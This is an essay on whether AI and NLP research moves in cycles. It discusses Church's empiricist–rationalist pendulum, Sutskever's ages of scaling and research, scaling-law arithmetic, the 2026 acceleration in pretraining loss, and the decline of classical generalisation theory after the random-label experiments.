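### How statistics took over in the 1990s

The statistical revival began in the middle of Church's rationalist decade. During the 1970s IBM wanted new uses for its mainframes, and a group under Frederick Jelinek took up speech recognition. Many researchers believed that a program needed knowledge of the world to analyse a sentence. They often cited the pair "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". Finding the verb in each apparently requires knowing that there are fruit flies but no time flies.

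Jelinek's group did without such knowledge and used a hidden Markov model. A model of this kind assumes that a sequence nobody can observe directly, here the speaker's words, has produced the sequence that the machine does observe, the sounds. Besides the probabilities of one word following another, it needs to know how likely each word is to produce particular sounds. The recogniser then looks for the words that maximise

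P(words) × P(sounds | words).

Both probabilities come from data, so the group was glad to have IBM's antitrust documents. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. The group extended its methods to translation later in the decade. Jelinek became famous for joking that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Church quotes a milder version in which the linguist leaves rather than being fired.

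Church gives practical reasons for what happened next. Researchers had once considered a collection of one million words large, but by 1993 many places had hundreds of millions. Funding for AI had collapsed, and sponsors liked methods that produced steady, measurable results. Church and his allies therefore proposed putting the hard problems aside and working on easier ones, such as labelling each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They expected to win a little room for this work, but it took over the field. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that very few papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were a decade later.

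The best evidence for the date of the change comes from Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, published in 2008. They analysed about 12,500 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's public archive. (Church's figure of 16,500 is for the whole archive.) Their program found "topics", meaning groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers, and estimated how much of each paper belonged to each topic. If a year has *C* papers, the strength of topic *z* in that year is

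(1/*C*) Σ p(*z* | *d*),

where the sum runs over the year's papers *d*. This is the kind of measure that the phase view lacks, because nobody has to decide which papers count as famous. Some judgement remains, since the researchers named the topics and chose the starting words for several of them.

The topic they called "probabilistic models" began to rise in 1988. They looked at the ten papers from that year scoring highest on probabilistic models and classification. Six were about speech or came from people who had already published on speech recognition, including the groups at IBM and AT&T. Only one of the ten appeared at the ACL's own conference. Speech recognition belonged to electrical engineering, where statistics had been normal for years. The revival therefore looks more like one field borrowing from a neighboring field, as machine learning was about to do with statistics, than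 like students rebelling against their teachers.

The study cannot show an oscillation, however, because it covers only 1978 to 2006. A swing in each direction would take forty years.

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, used the same archive but tracked researchers. For each year they counted how many people had written on each pair of topics, and then grouped the years with similar patterns. This produced four periods between 1980 and 2008, each lasting six to nine years. The second, from 1989 to 1994, coincides with a series of tests sponsored by the US government. In one, programs read messages and filled in forms about the events described. In another, they answered spoken questions about flights. DARPA strongly encouraged the researchers it funded to attend the workshops, where speech and text specialists met. The tests brought new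 people into the field, and many of the researchers involved moved on to probabilistic methods. So a funder was partly responsible for the change that the pendulum story attributes to a rebellious generation.

### The return to rationalism that did not happen

Church (2004) had already forecast, in *Speech and Language Processing*, that rationalism would revive in the 2010s, "assuming a 40-year cycle". He also discussed two other patterns, steady progress and sudden breaks that make old assumptions useless.

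The 2011 article includes a chart with two lines. One, which Church fitted to two colleagues' surveys, shows the growing share of statistical papers at ACL meetings. The other is the pendulum, a smooth wave that, according to the caption, "is drawn to make a point". Church responds in a footnote to a reviewer who noticed a problem with the 1930s. A twenty-year swing implies a peak of rationalism in that decade, but Church concedes that both schools were prominent then. He also doubts that anyone could trace such peaks back to Descartes. That leaves three decades to support the claim, enough for one full cycle, and Church, who chose them, took part in the last.

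The forecast briefly looked right. Przepiórkowski (2012), in *Linguistics for Language Technologies, Language Technologies for Linguistics*, saw the beginning of another rationalist turn. The best translation systems were using more linguistic knowledge, and Watson, the IBM system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, relied on a large grammar of English. But AlexNet won its image-recognition contest in 2012, and within a few years neural networks had taken over language processing too.

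Church and Liberman accept that the forecast was wrong. They relabel the 2010s "Empiricism III", following the empiricisms of the 1950s and 1990s. They write that the next generation did rebel, but it revived neural networks instead of grammar. They also regret the talk of pendulums and rebellions, because several positions can usually coexist, sometimes in the same person.

The new label is accurate, but it gives up the alternation, because one empiricist phase now follows another. One could instead treat the years since 1990 as a single long empiricist phase, but without the twenty-year period the claim can't predict anything. One reader's notes on *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* quote a later paper in which Church and a co-author call the forecast "more of a plea for inclusiveness". That description fits the 2011 article, which is mostly about what students should learn, but the 2004 version,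 with its forty-year cycle, reads more like a prediction.

Researchers did more or less use up the facts that short *n*-grams can capture, as Church expected. Fernando Pereira, who had worked on such models, gave an account of this in 2017. Methods based on counting did much better on their own tests than in real use, because the tests covered narrow subjects such as travel and business news. The methods also could not generalise between similar words, so a program that had often seen "drank tea" learned nothing from it about "drank cocoa". Pereira and others tried many remedies, which either did not work or needed too much computing power.

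Neural networks could generalise in this way, and they kept track of earlier words more flexibly than any fixed window could. They overtook the older methods first at predicting text and then at translation. The old limits did matter, as Church had warned, but researchers overcame them with a better way of learning from data. His explanation for the cycle also assumes that only rationalists can solve the problems empiricists leave behind, which proved false in the 2010s.

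Pereira did notice one rationalist habit coming back. Some neural-network researchers had begun testing their programs on toy language problems, where they could control the conditions, much as rationalists had done decades before. Rationalists who had converted to empiricism complained that toy problems were not real life.

Dividing the field into two schools also leaves out much of what changed. Church and Liberman trace three lines of work: logic, probability, and a third that runs from a 1936 method of Ronald Fisher's through the perceptron to deep learning. Fisher's method assigns items to categories by comparing a weighted sum of their measurements with a threshold, which requires neither logic nor a theory of probability. In Church's original scheme, the decline of neural networks in the 1990s and their later return both happened within one school, empiricism.

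### Spärck Jones's periods

Karen Spärck Jones, who worked on language processing at Cambridge from the field's early days, divided the same history differently. Her 2001 review, as Przepiórkowski summarises it, begins with a period of machine translation and a focus on syntax, which lasted until the late 1960s. A decade of AI-style work on knowledge and inference followed, and then a period of formal grammar and logic that ended in the early 1990s. Statistical methods dominated only after that, so on this account the field was mainly symbolic for some forty years and then changed once.

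The two histories disagree most about the 1950s. *Introduction* (Sparck Jones, Gazdar and Needham, 2000) describes work on text since that decade as mostly rule-based, though a minority used data all along. Church's empiricists of the 1950s are an information theorist, a psychologist and two linguists, while his empiricists of the 1990s are two industrial laboratories. He seems to compare the intellectual climate of one decade with the working methods of another. That comparison could show a swing even if people who wrote language programs never changed their minds before 1988.

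Spärck Jones also doubted that Chomsky had ever had so much influence on the field. When Minsky said at a meeting in 2006 that Chomsky had blocked computational linguistics for forty years, she disagreed in *Computational Linguistics*. She thought researchers who used computers had worked independently of mainstream linguistics since the 1970s, because they needed procedures for parsing a sentence or choosing the sense of a word, and mainstream linguists did not study procedures. If she was right, Church's generation faced a weaker orthodoxy than he remembers.

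By 2000 Sparck Jones and her colleagues were more interested in combining the approaches than in which was winning. For example, a system can use statistics to choose among the analyses a grammar allows, or build a linguist's categories into a hidden Markov model. They list six things that text researchers had learned from speech researchers over fifteen years, including that it makes sense to measure performance, but found "not enough to list" that speech researchers had learned from text researchers.

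### Proof checkers and the return of logic

In 2025 and 2026 researchers increasingly used language models together with proof checkers such as Lean, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This might be the rationalist revival arriving late, because people wrote the rules, and a proof that breaks one fails however many similar proofs the model saw in training. It also fits Church and Liberman's expectation that the future would combine logic, probability and neural networks in new proportions.

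A language model with a proof checker is much harder to call a swing of the pendulum. The rationalists of the 1970s wanted to analyse sentences with explicit rules. Here a neural network trained on data finds the proof, and the rules are used only to check whether it is acceptable. Google's researchers had proposed something similar for speech synthesis in 2019, with a network that determines how to read written text aloud and an old-fashioned finite-state grammar that prevents embarrassing mistakes. Church and Liberman call that system a hybrid, and the term also fits a language model with a proof checker better than a swing of the pendulum does.

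Developers can use the checker's verdicts to train the next model, so logic becomes a source of training data. Church's pendulum would swing back only if researchers lost faith in learning from data, and a proof checker gives them more reason to rely on such learning.

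## Ages of research and ages of scaling

Like Church, Ilya Sutskever dates his periods and expects an earlier one to return. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that roughly 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Sutskever co-invented AlexNet and was OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence, a research company that does not yet sell anything.

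### Sutskever's argument

According to Sutskever, researchers before 2020 tinkered and hoped for interesting results. Then scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave companies a recipe for pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. They could train a larger network with more data and computing power and be fairly sure of getting a better model. Companies loved this because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas money spent on open-ended research might produce nothing.

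Sutskever thinks the pretraining recipe must run out because the supply of text is finite. Companies will then have to find a different kind of pretraining or rely on something else, such as reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the model works through a problem and gets a score at the end, which training uses to adjust every step the model took. A model may take thousands of steps to get one score, so this method uses a lot of computing power for little learning. Sutskever had gathered from Twitter that companies already spent more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. He was reluctant to call that scaling and preferred to ask whether companies could use their computers more productively.

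Sutskever also argues that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room". Everybody did the same thing, and the industry ended up with more companies than ideas. He thinks a lack of computing power is no longer the main obstacle to proving good ideas, as it was in the 1990s. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and asked how a small laboratory would recognise the next one. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that his company had enough computing power to prove its ideas, since its rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. He has an obvious interest in this claim because it concerns his own company.

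Sutskever said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, because models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours. Many listeners took him to mean that scaling was finished, but within days he clarified that it would keep bringing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). The clarification makes his forecast hard to refute, because better models do not count against it and he will not discuss his ideas about what is missing.

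Unlike most talk of cycles, this account offers a mechanism. When one recipe succeeds, researchers neglect other ideas, and they go back to looking for them when they reach the recipe's limits. But the account covers only one return to research, which was just beginning when he announced it.

### Yao's two halves

Earlier in 2025 Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, had also written about a "recipe" and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. Yao's essay *The Second Half* describes AI as at half-time. In the first half, researchers invented methods, showed on benchmarks that they worked, and made harder benchmarks when the old ones became easy. Methods got far more credit than benchmarks. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark it used has about 1,300.

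Yao's recipe consists of pretraining, scale and reasoning. Reinforcement learning researchers had concentrated on the learning algorithm and usually trained each program from scratch, so mastering one game did not help a program play the next. Pretraining on text supplied the missing general knowledge, and reasoning in words let a model apply it. For example, a model playing a game for the first time can work out that a dungeon is dangerous, that it needs a weapon and that a locked chest might hold one.

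Yao thinks this works so well that inventing a method for one task is seldom worthwhile. The new method might improve results by 5%, and then the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for the task. The recipe soon solves harder benchmarks too. He therefore argues that researchers should spend the second half deciding what to measure. Most tests make an agent work alone, whereas real customer-service staff talk to the customer throughout. Most also treat tasks as unrelated, although a software engineer gets better at a company's code by working on it.

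Sutskever thinks the recipe is missing something, while Yao thinks it can solve nearly anything that researchers know how to test. Their views still overlap, since Yao wants new tests partly to force researchers to invent methods that go beyond the recipe. But Yao's halves each happen only once, so he is describing a shift in what is scarce and doesn't claim that there is a cycle.

### How a scaling law works

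The low-risk recipe rested on scaling laws, formulas fitted to past training runs that predict a model's loss from its size, data or computing power. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability *p* to "chocolate". The loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 if *p* is one half and 2.3 if *p* is one tenth. The average loss over a whole text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

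*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic law as

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *AC*^(−*α*),

where *C* can stand for computing power. *L*∞ is a floor that more computing power cannot remove, since nobody could predict every word of a text. The constant *A* sets the size of the removable part, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it shrinks.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor on the loss and found an exponent of about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A hundredfold increase, which is what Sutskever had in mind, cuts it by about 21%.

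That 11% is a share of the whole loss. Fits that include a floor give a larger exponent for the loss above it. The best known of these is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) puts its exponent at 0.155 to 0.178. At 0.155, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, compared with 11% at the smaller exponent.

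Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 and the floor is 1.7. The two laws then give:

| Computing power | No floor, exponent 0.05 | Floor of 1.7, exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 times | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| 100 times | 1.99 | 2.09 |
| 10,000 times | 1.58 | 1.89 |

Over the first tenfold increase, the two laws almost agree, even though their exponents differ by a factor of three. By the last row, the law without a floor predicts a loss below the other law's floor. This is why the published exponents look more contradictory than they are. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed them and found that nearly every fit without a floor gives an exponent of about 0.05, including one to Chinchilla's own data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half of what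 it should be. The two groups also counted computing power differently. The 2020 group left out the computing power used by the layers that convert words to numbers and back, which matters most in small models.

The figure of 0.05 therefore comes from one kind of fit and is not a general constant. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared the laws and found similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 arithmetic operations, but strong disagreement outside that range. Kaplan and colleagues had already predicted that the laws would break down before reaching the very large scales at which their own formulas for data and computing power contradicted each other.

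The laws also differed on how to divide extra computing power between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in computing power, the 2020 law favored a model about five times as large and only twice as much data. Under the Chinchilla law, model and data should each grow a little more than threefold. A newer fit in *Skaling* (2026) gives a best ratio of data to model size that differs from Chinchilla's by up to a hundredfold at the largest scales.

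Scaling laws mattered to companies because a law fitted to cheap training runs could predict the result of an expensive one. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. But a scaling law relates computing power to loss and does not describe what a model with a given loss can do, so it cannot be used to predict whether a hundredfold increase in computing power would produce a different kind of model.

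### The acceleration of 2026

Almost exactly a year after Sutskever's interview, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published figures that allow a partial test. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that progress in prediction is the thing to track, because most techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

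Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed pretraining loss for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Two straight lines that meet in February 2026 fit the data on 13 models well. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code therefore grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year afterward. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

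Under a scaling law, one would normally expect the opposite. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the quantity being reduced falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drops get smaller and the line flattens.

The timing of OpenAI's pretraining improvements does not fit Sutskever's account well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's pretraining loss therefore barely moved for most of the supposed age of scaling and fell steeply after that age was supposed to be over.

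OpenAI's models got much better in the flat years, but mostly for reasons that pretraining loss does not measure. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Sutskever had described this change in 2025, saying that companies had already moved from one kind of scaling to another.

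The bend could be partly an artefact. OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures do not correct for this, they understate progress before 2025 and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. But if the newest models all split text in the same way, the change could not explain the steep fall among them.

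*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) plots the losses of models from another company, Anthropic, which Kaplan co-founded after his work on the 2020 scaling law. These losses also fall over time.

### New ideas or more computing power

OpenAI plotted loss against the date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show whether the newer models lie further along the old curve or on a lower one. Without those figures, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

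Whether scale alone could make the line seven times as steep depends on how fast a company was already adding computing power. When the exponent is small, the yearly fall in loss is roughly proportional to the growth in the logarithm of computing power, so the company would have to raise its yearly growth factor to about the seventh power. If it had been tripling the computing power behind its base models every year, it would have to start multiplying that power by 3^7, or 2,187, every year, which nobody could do. If it had been adding only 30% a year, it would have to multiply by 1.3^7, or about six, which is expensive but possible.

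OpenAI may well have been closer to the second case. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong forum commenter gw says it is common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. So gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used stored-up computing power that it had not yet put into a big run. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" but does not insist that it is true.

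GPT-4.5 gives some support to the part about scale. It was larger than the models released around the same time, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached with a bigger model.

There is also good evidence that better methods can greatly lower loss. Magic, a company that develops coding models, had too few chips to compete on scale. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), its team matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about 50 times less computing power. The advantage was 48-fold on private code, 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. When the team then used about ten times more computing power, loss on the research papers fell by another 6%, compared with about 12% for each of the two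 previous tenfold increases.

I think a mixture of causes most likely explains OpenAI's bend, though the proportions can't be determined from the published data. If computing power was the main cause, then scaling at OpenAI paused in the middle of Sutskever's age of scaling and resumed just as he announced its end. He could still be right that something important is missing, but his dates would be wrong for OpenAI, where he used to work.

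If new ideas produced most of the improvement, 2026 looks more like an age of research. But those ideas improved pretraining, the recipe Sutskever expected to run out, and gw says researchers developed many of them in 2024 and 2025. Sutskever mentioned a "souped-up pretraining" with a different recipe as one way forward, so this result also fits his view. Neither answer supports a clean break between the two ages around 2025.

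### Whether research and scaling were ever separate

A more basic objection to these periods is that nobody could scale for long without doing research. As runs get larger, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and the work becomes very slow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, argue that model research contributed mainly by removing such obstacles. For example, models with a router and many "experts" can grow with little extra computation, and a program called FlashAttention calculates attention with far less memory.

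In a small experiment, they took a published model design and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained different combinations with up to 10^19 operations each. Because the training texts differed, they compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Finding, extracting and filtering text is research too, and most of these years fall within the age of scaling. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for very large models, which can absorb almost anything.

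One could still try to separate the two by calling movement along a curve "scaling" and a shift to a lower curve "research". This works if a new method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, but many methods don't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Someone who measures the benefit when researchers discover the method will credit nearly all later progress to scale, while someone who measures it after the larger run will credit much more of that progress to the method.

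Chinchilla's scaling law, which replaced the 2020 law, was a research result about how to scale, published two years into the age of scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much computing power a developer saves by dividing it between model size and data as Chinchilla's law recommends. The saving grows with scale, so the result was worth most to the companies that scaled furthest.

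Reasoning models also arrived during that age. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time they appeared. Developers were making several changes at once, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the new method and the extra scale arrived at the same time. Sutskever cites the reasoning in o1, OpenAI's first such model, as an idea that did not need the most computing power in the world.

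He could reply that his periods describe what companies were betting on, and that laboratories after 2020 bet mainly on size. That is probably true, and it explains why so many of them built similar models. But it is a claim about strategy and fashion, and does not show that new methods stopped mattering for five years. It resembles the weaker reading of the three-phase view, in which a phase is only the kind of work that gets the most attention.

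The distinction between research and scaling may become even harder to draw. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms may come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that many past improvements in training data are the kind an automated researcher could find by training models on different data and comparing them. A company that buys more chips to run such experiments is both scaling and doing research.

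## Whether theory is returning to machine learning

Sutskever's ages do not include one for theory, but on the three-phase view, theory should come next, after more than a decade of system building. In April 2026, fourteen researchers argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) that such a theory was coming. They called it "learning mechanics" and modelled it on physics. Machine learning already had a respected body of theory, so whether learning mechanics is a return to theory depends on what the older theory offered and why it lost its standing.

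### What classical learning theory promised

A program's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Users care about its test error, which is the share of new examples that it gets wrong. Classical learning theory, which descends from the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis and of Valiant, provided an upper limit on the difference between the two. Researchers call this limit a generalization bound, and they can calculate it without seeing any new examples.

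The simplest bound starts from one classifier that somebody chose before looking at the data. Suppose they measure its error on *n* independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its true error is more than *ε* above the measured error is at most e^(−2*nε*²). Training is different, because it picks a classifier after seeing the data and may pick one that did well by luck. If the model can represent *H* different classifiers, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than *ε* is at most *H* times as large. Setting that chance equal to a small number *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every classifier that the model can represent satisfies

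test error ≤ training error + √[(ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*].

This is a worst-case guarantee, since it holds for any source of data and any way of choosing among the classifiers. But it assumes that the old and new examples are drawn independently from one population. *On Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Recht and a co-author, 2026) identifies this assumption as the basis of the traditional analysis.

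The bound is very good for a small model. If a program chooses among a million rules using 50,000 images, and *δ* is 0.05, then ln *H* is about 13.8 and the test error is at most 1.3 percentage points above the training error.

If a neural network has a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and ln *H* is about 22.2 million. With the same 50,000 images, dividing ln *H* by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 14.9, so the test error is at most 1,490 percentage points above the training error. No classifier can be wrong more than 100% of the time, so this bound, though true, is useless. With one bit per weight, the bound is 263 points. With 32-bit weights, a guarantee of 10 points would take about 1.1 billion images.

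Theorists knew that counting every possible network was crude, and they had subtler measures of a model's complexity. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, researchers were cautiously optimistic in early 2016 that one of these would work. Real networks did well on new images, so perhaps training produced only simple networks. Some researchers tried to measure that simplicity by the size of the weights, others by how little the result of training changed when they removed one training example.

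### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment published at the end of that year made most of those hopes look mistaken. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Samy Bengio (not the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio) and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The labels no longer had any relation to the images, so one might expect training to fail or at least to slow down badly.

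Instead, the networks memorised the labels. The researchers kept the same settings, and training took only a little longer than before. These are their results without any of the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
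| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On ImageNet, a far larger dataset, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit pictures made of random noise.

If a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the network and the training method, it must cover both runs, because only the labels changed between them. With random labels, the training error is zero and the test error is about 90%, so the bound cannot be lower than about 90 points, however it is derived. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the small Inception network's actual gap was 14 points, so it is too loose to explain the smaller gap.

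One of the subtler measures, Rademacher complexity, is practically a description of the experiment. It gives each example a random label *σ*ᵢ of +1 or −1, finds the classifier *h* that agrees with those labels best, and averages over many random labellings:

E[ max over *h* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ) ].

If some network can match any labelling, the result is 1. The corresponding bound adds this number to the training error, so the bound is at least 100%.

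Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters is large enough to memorise any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 103,072 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

The usual techniques against memorisation did not explain the good results on true labels either. They improved test accuracy by a few points, but the networks did well without them. (In one case such a technique did matter, since AlexNet could not fit the random labels when a penalty on large weights was in force.)

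*The paper that killed deep learning theory* admits that its title exaggerates. One reader replied that a standard 2014 textbook already covered another kind of bound, which gives simpler classifiers tighter guarantees. The paper's argument doesn't rule out these bounds, because the classifier that fits true labels may be simpler than the one that fits random labels. But someone still has to find the right measure of simplicity and show that training favours classifiers that are simple by that measure. Zhang and colleagues republished their paper in 2021 with "(Still)" added to the title. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the New York University professor Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that people exaggerate how mysterious deep learning is, while *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle.

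### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Benjamin Recht, who helped to write the random-label paper, and Ali Rahimi of Google received an award at NIPS, the main neural-network conference, for an older paper on kernel methods. Rahimi used the acceptance speech to argue that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with discovering metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but said they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He did not want systems that govern healthcare and elections to rest on that kind of knowledge.

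One of his examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. Almost everyone used it, but nobody could explain why it helped. Others concerned gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the error. On one small two-layer network, it never settled at a minimum. In other cases, changing how the software rounded or added up numbers led to very different results.

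A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) corrected some of the examples in *An Addendum to Alchemy*. They explained that the rounding failure was an ordinary software bug, in which a setting of 0.999 became 1 and caused divisions by zero. A colleague had objected that the two-layer problem was absurdly lopsided, so they tried a far milder version and saw similar behaviour. They also regretted that Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence saying that batch normalization works amazingly well.

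Yann LeCun replied the day after the speech in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge of alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as when the telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance.

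LeCun also thought the complaint was dangerous. Neural networks had worked well in the 1990s but came with no guarantee that training would succeed, so researchers dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with better proofs, such as support vector machines. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. He said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the state of understanding, he should work on improving it.

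In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi largely agreed. "Math for math's sake won't help", he wrote. He said the problem was teaching, because newcomers saw experts handle whole models by intuition and had no small, well-understood pieces to learn from. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun liked the idea but warned that neural networks might not have simple theorems, just as the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow have no general solution that anyone can write down.

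Neither side in this dispute was asking for the old theory back, though people often remember it as a quarrel between theory and practice. Rahimi and Recht wrote that rigour, for them, mainly meant better experiments, like those physicists use to isolate a cause, and complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks. Langley had asked for much the same in 1988. The return of this demand after thirty years suggests a lasting weakness in the field more than a passing phase.

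Rahimi and several collaborators documented more examples in a 2018 conference paper, which Hutson covered for the journal *Science* in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* In 2019, LeCun repeated that technology usually comes before science, according to Harvard Magazine's *Neural-Network Pioneer Yann LeCun on AI and Physics*. But the outline of his talk *The Epistemology of Deep Learning* also includes the point that theory is good because it makes empiricism efficient, which is close to what Rahimi wanted. In 2024, the computer scientist Zico Kolter gave a conference workshop keynote titled *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

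### Learning mechanics

The 2026 proposal came out of a week's retreat in the Berkshires. Daniel Kunin, one of its two lead authors, said in Imbue's *Learning mechanics* that the group wrote it then because most of them had just finished their doctorates. The other lead author, Jamie Simon, whose work is funded by Imbue, an AI company, gave a reason more relevant to cycles in research. He said developers have largely settled on how to train big models, so there is now something stable to study, and large laboratories have whole teams measuring how each setting should change as models grow.

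Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging. One is that some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. Another is that real networks become easier to describe as their size tends to infinity, just as the ideal gas law is derived by imagining infinitely many particles but works for a real container of gas.

Theorists have to choose the right infinite-width limit. If they divide a layer's output by the square root of its width, which is 100 for a layer 10,000 units wide, then each weight in a very wide network hardly moves during training. The network behaves like a kernel method, which the older theory handles well, but its internal features never change, and real networks outperform it. Dividing by the width itself makes the weights move further, and the network learns features.

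The third line of evidence is regularities found by experiment. Scaling laws are the famous case, though nobody yet knows why they hold or can reliably predict their exponents. A less familiar one is the "edge of stability". At a small distance *x* from the bottom of a valley with curvature *λ*, the loss is roughly ½*λx*², and one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* moves the network from *x* to (1 − *ηλ*)*x*. If *λ* is greater than 2/*η*, every step overshoots by more than the last, and training should diverge. In experiments that use all the data at every step, the curvature climbs until it reaches about 2/*η* and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.02, it levels off near 100. Theorists have since worked out much of the reason, which is that the oscillations push the network towards regions of lower curvature.

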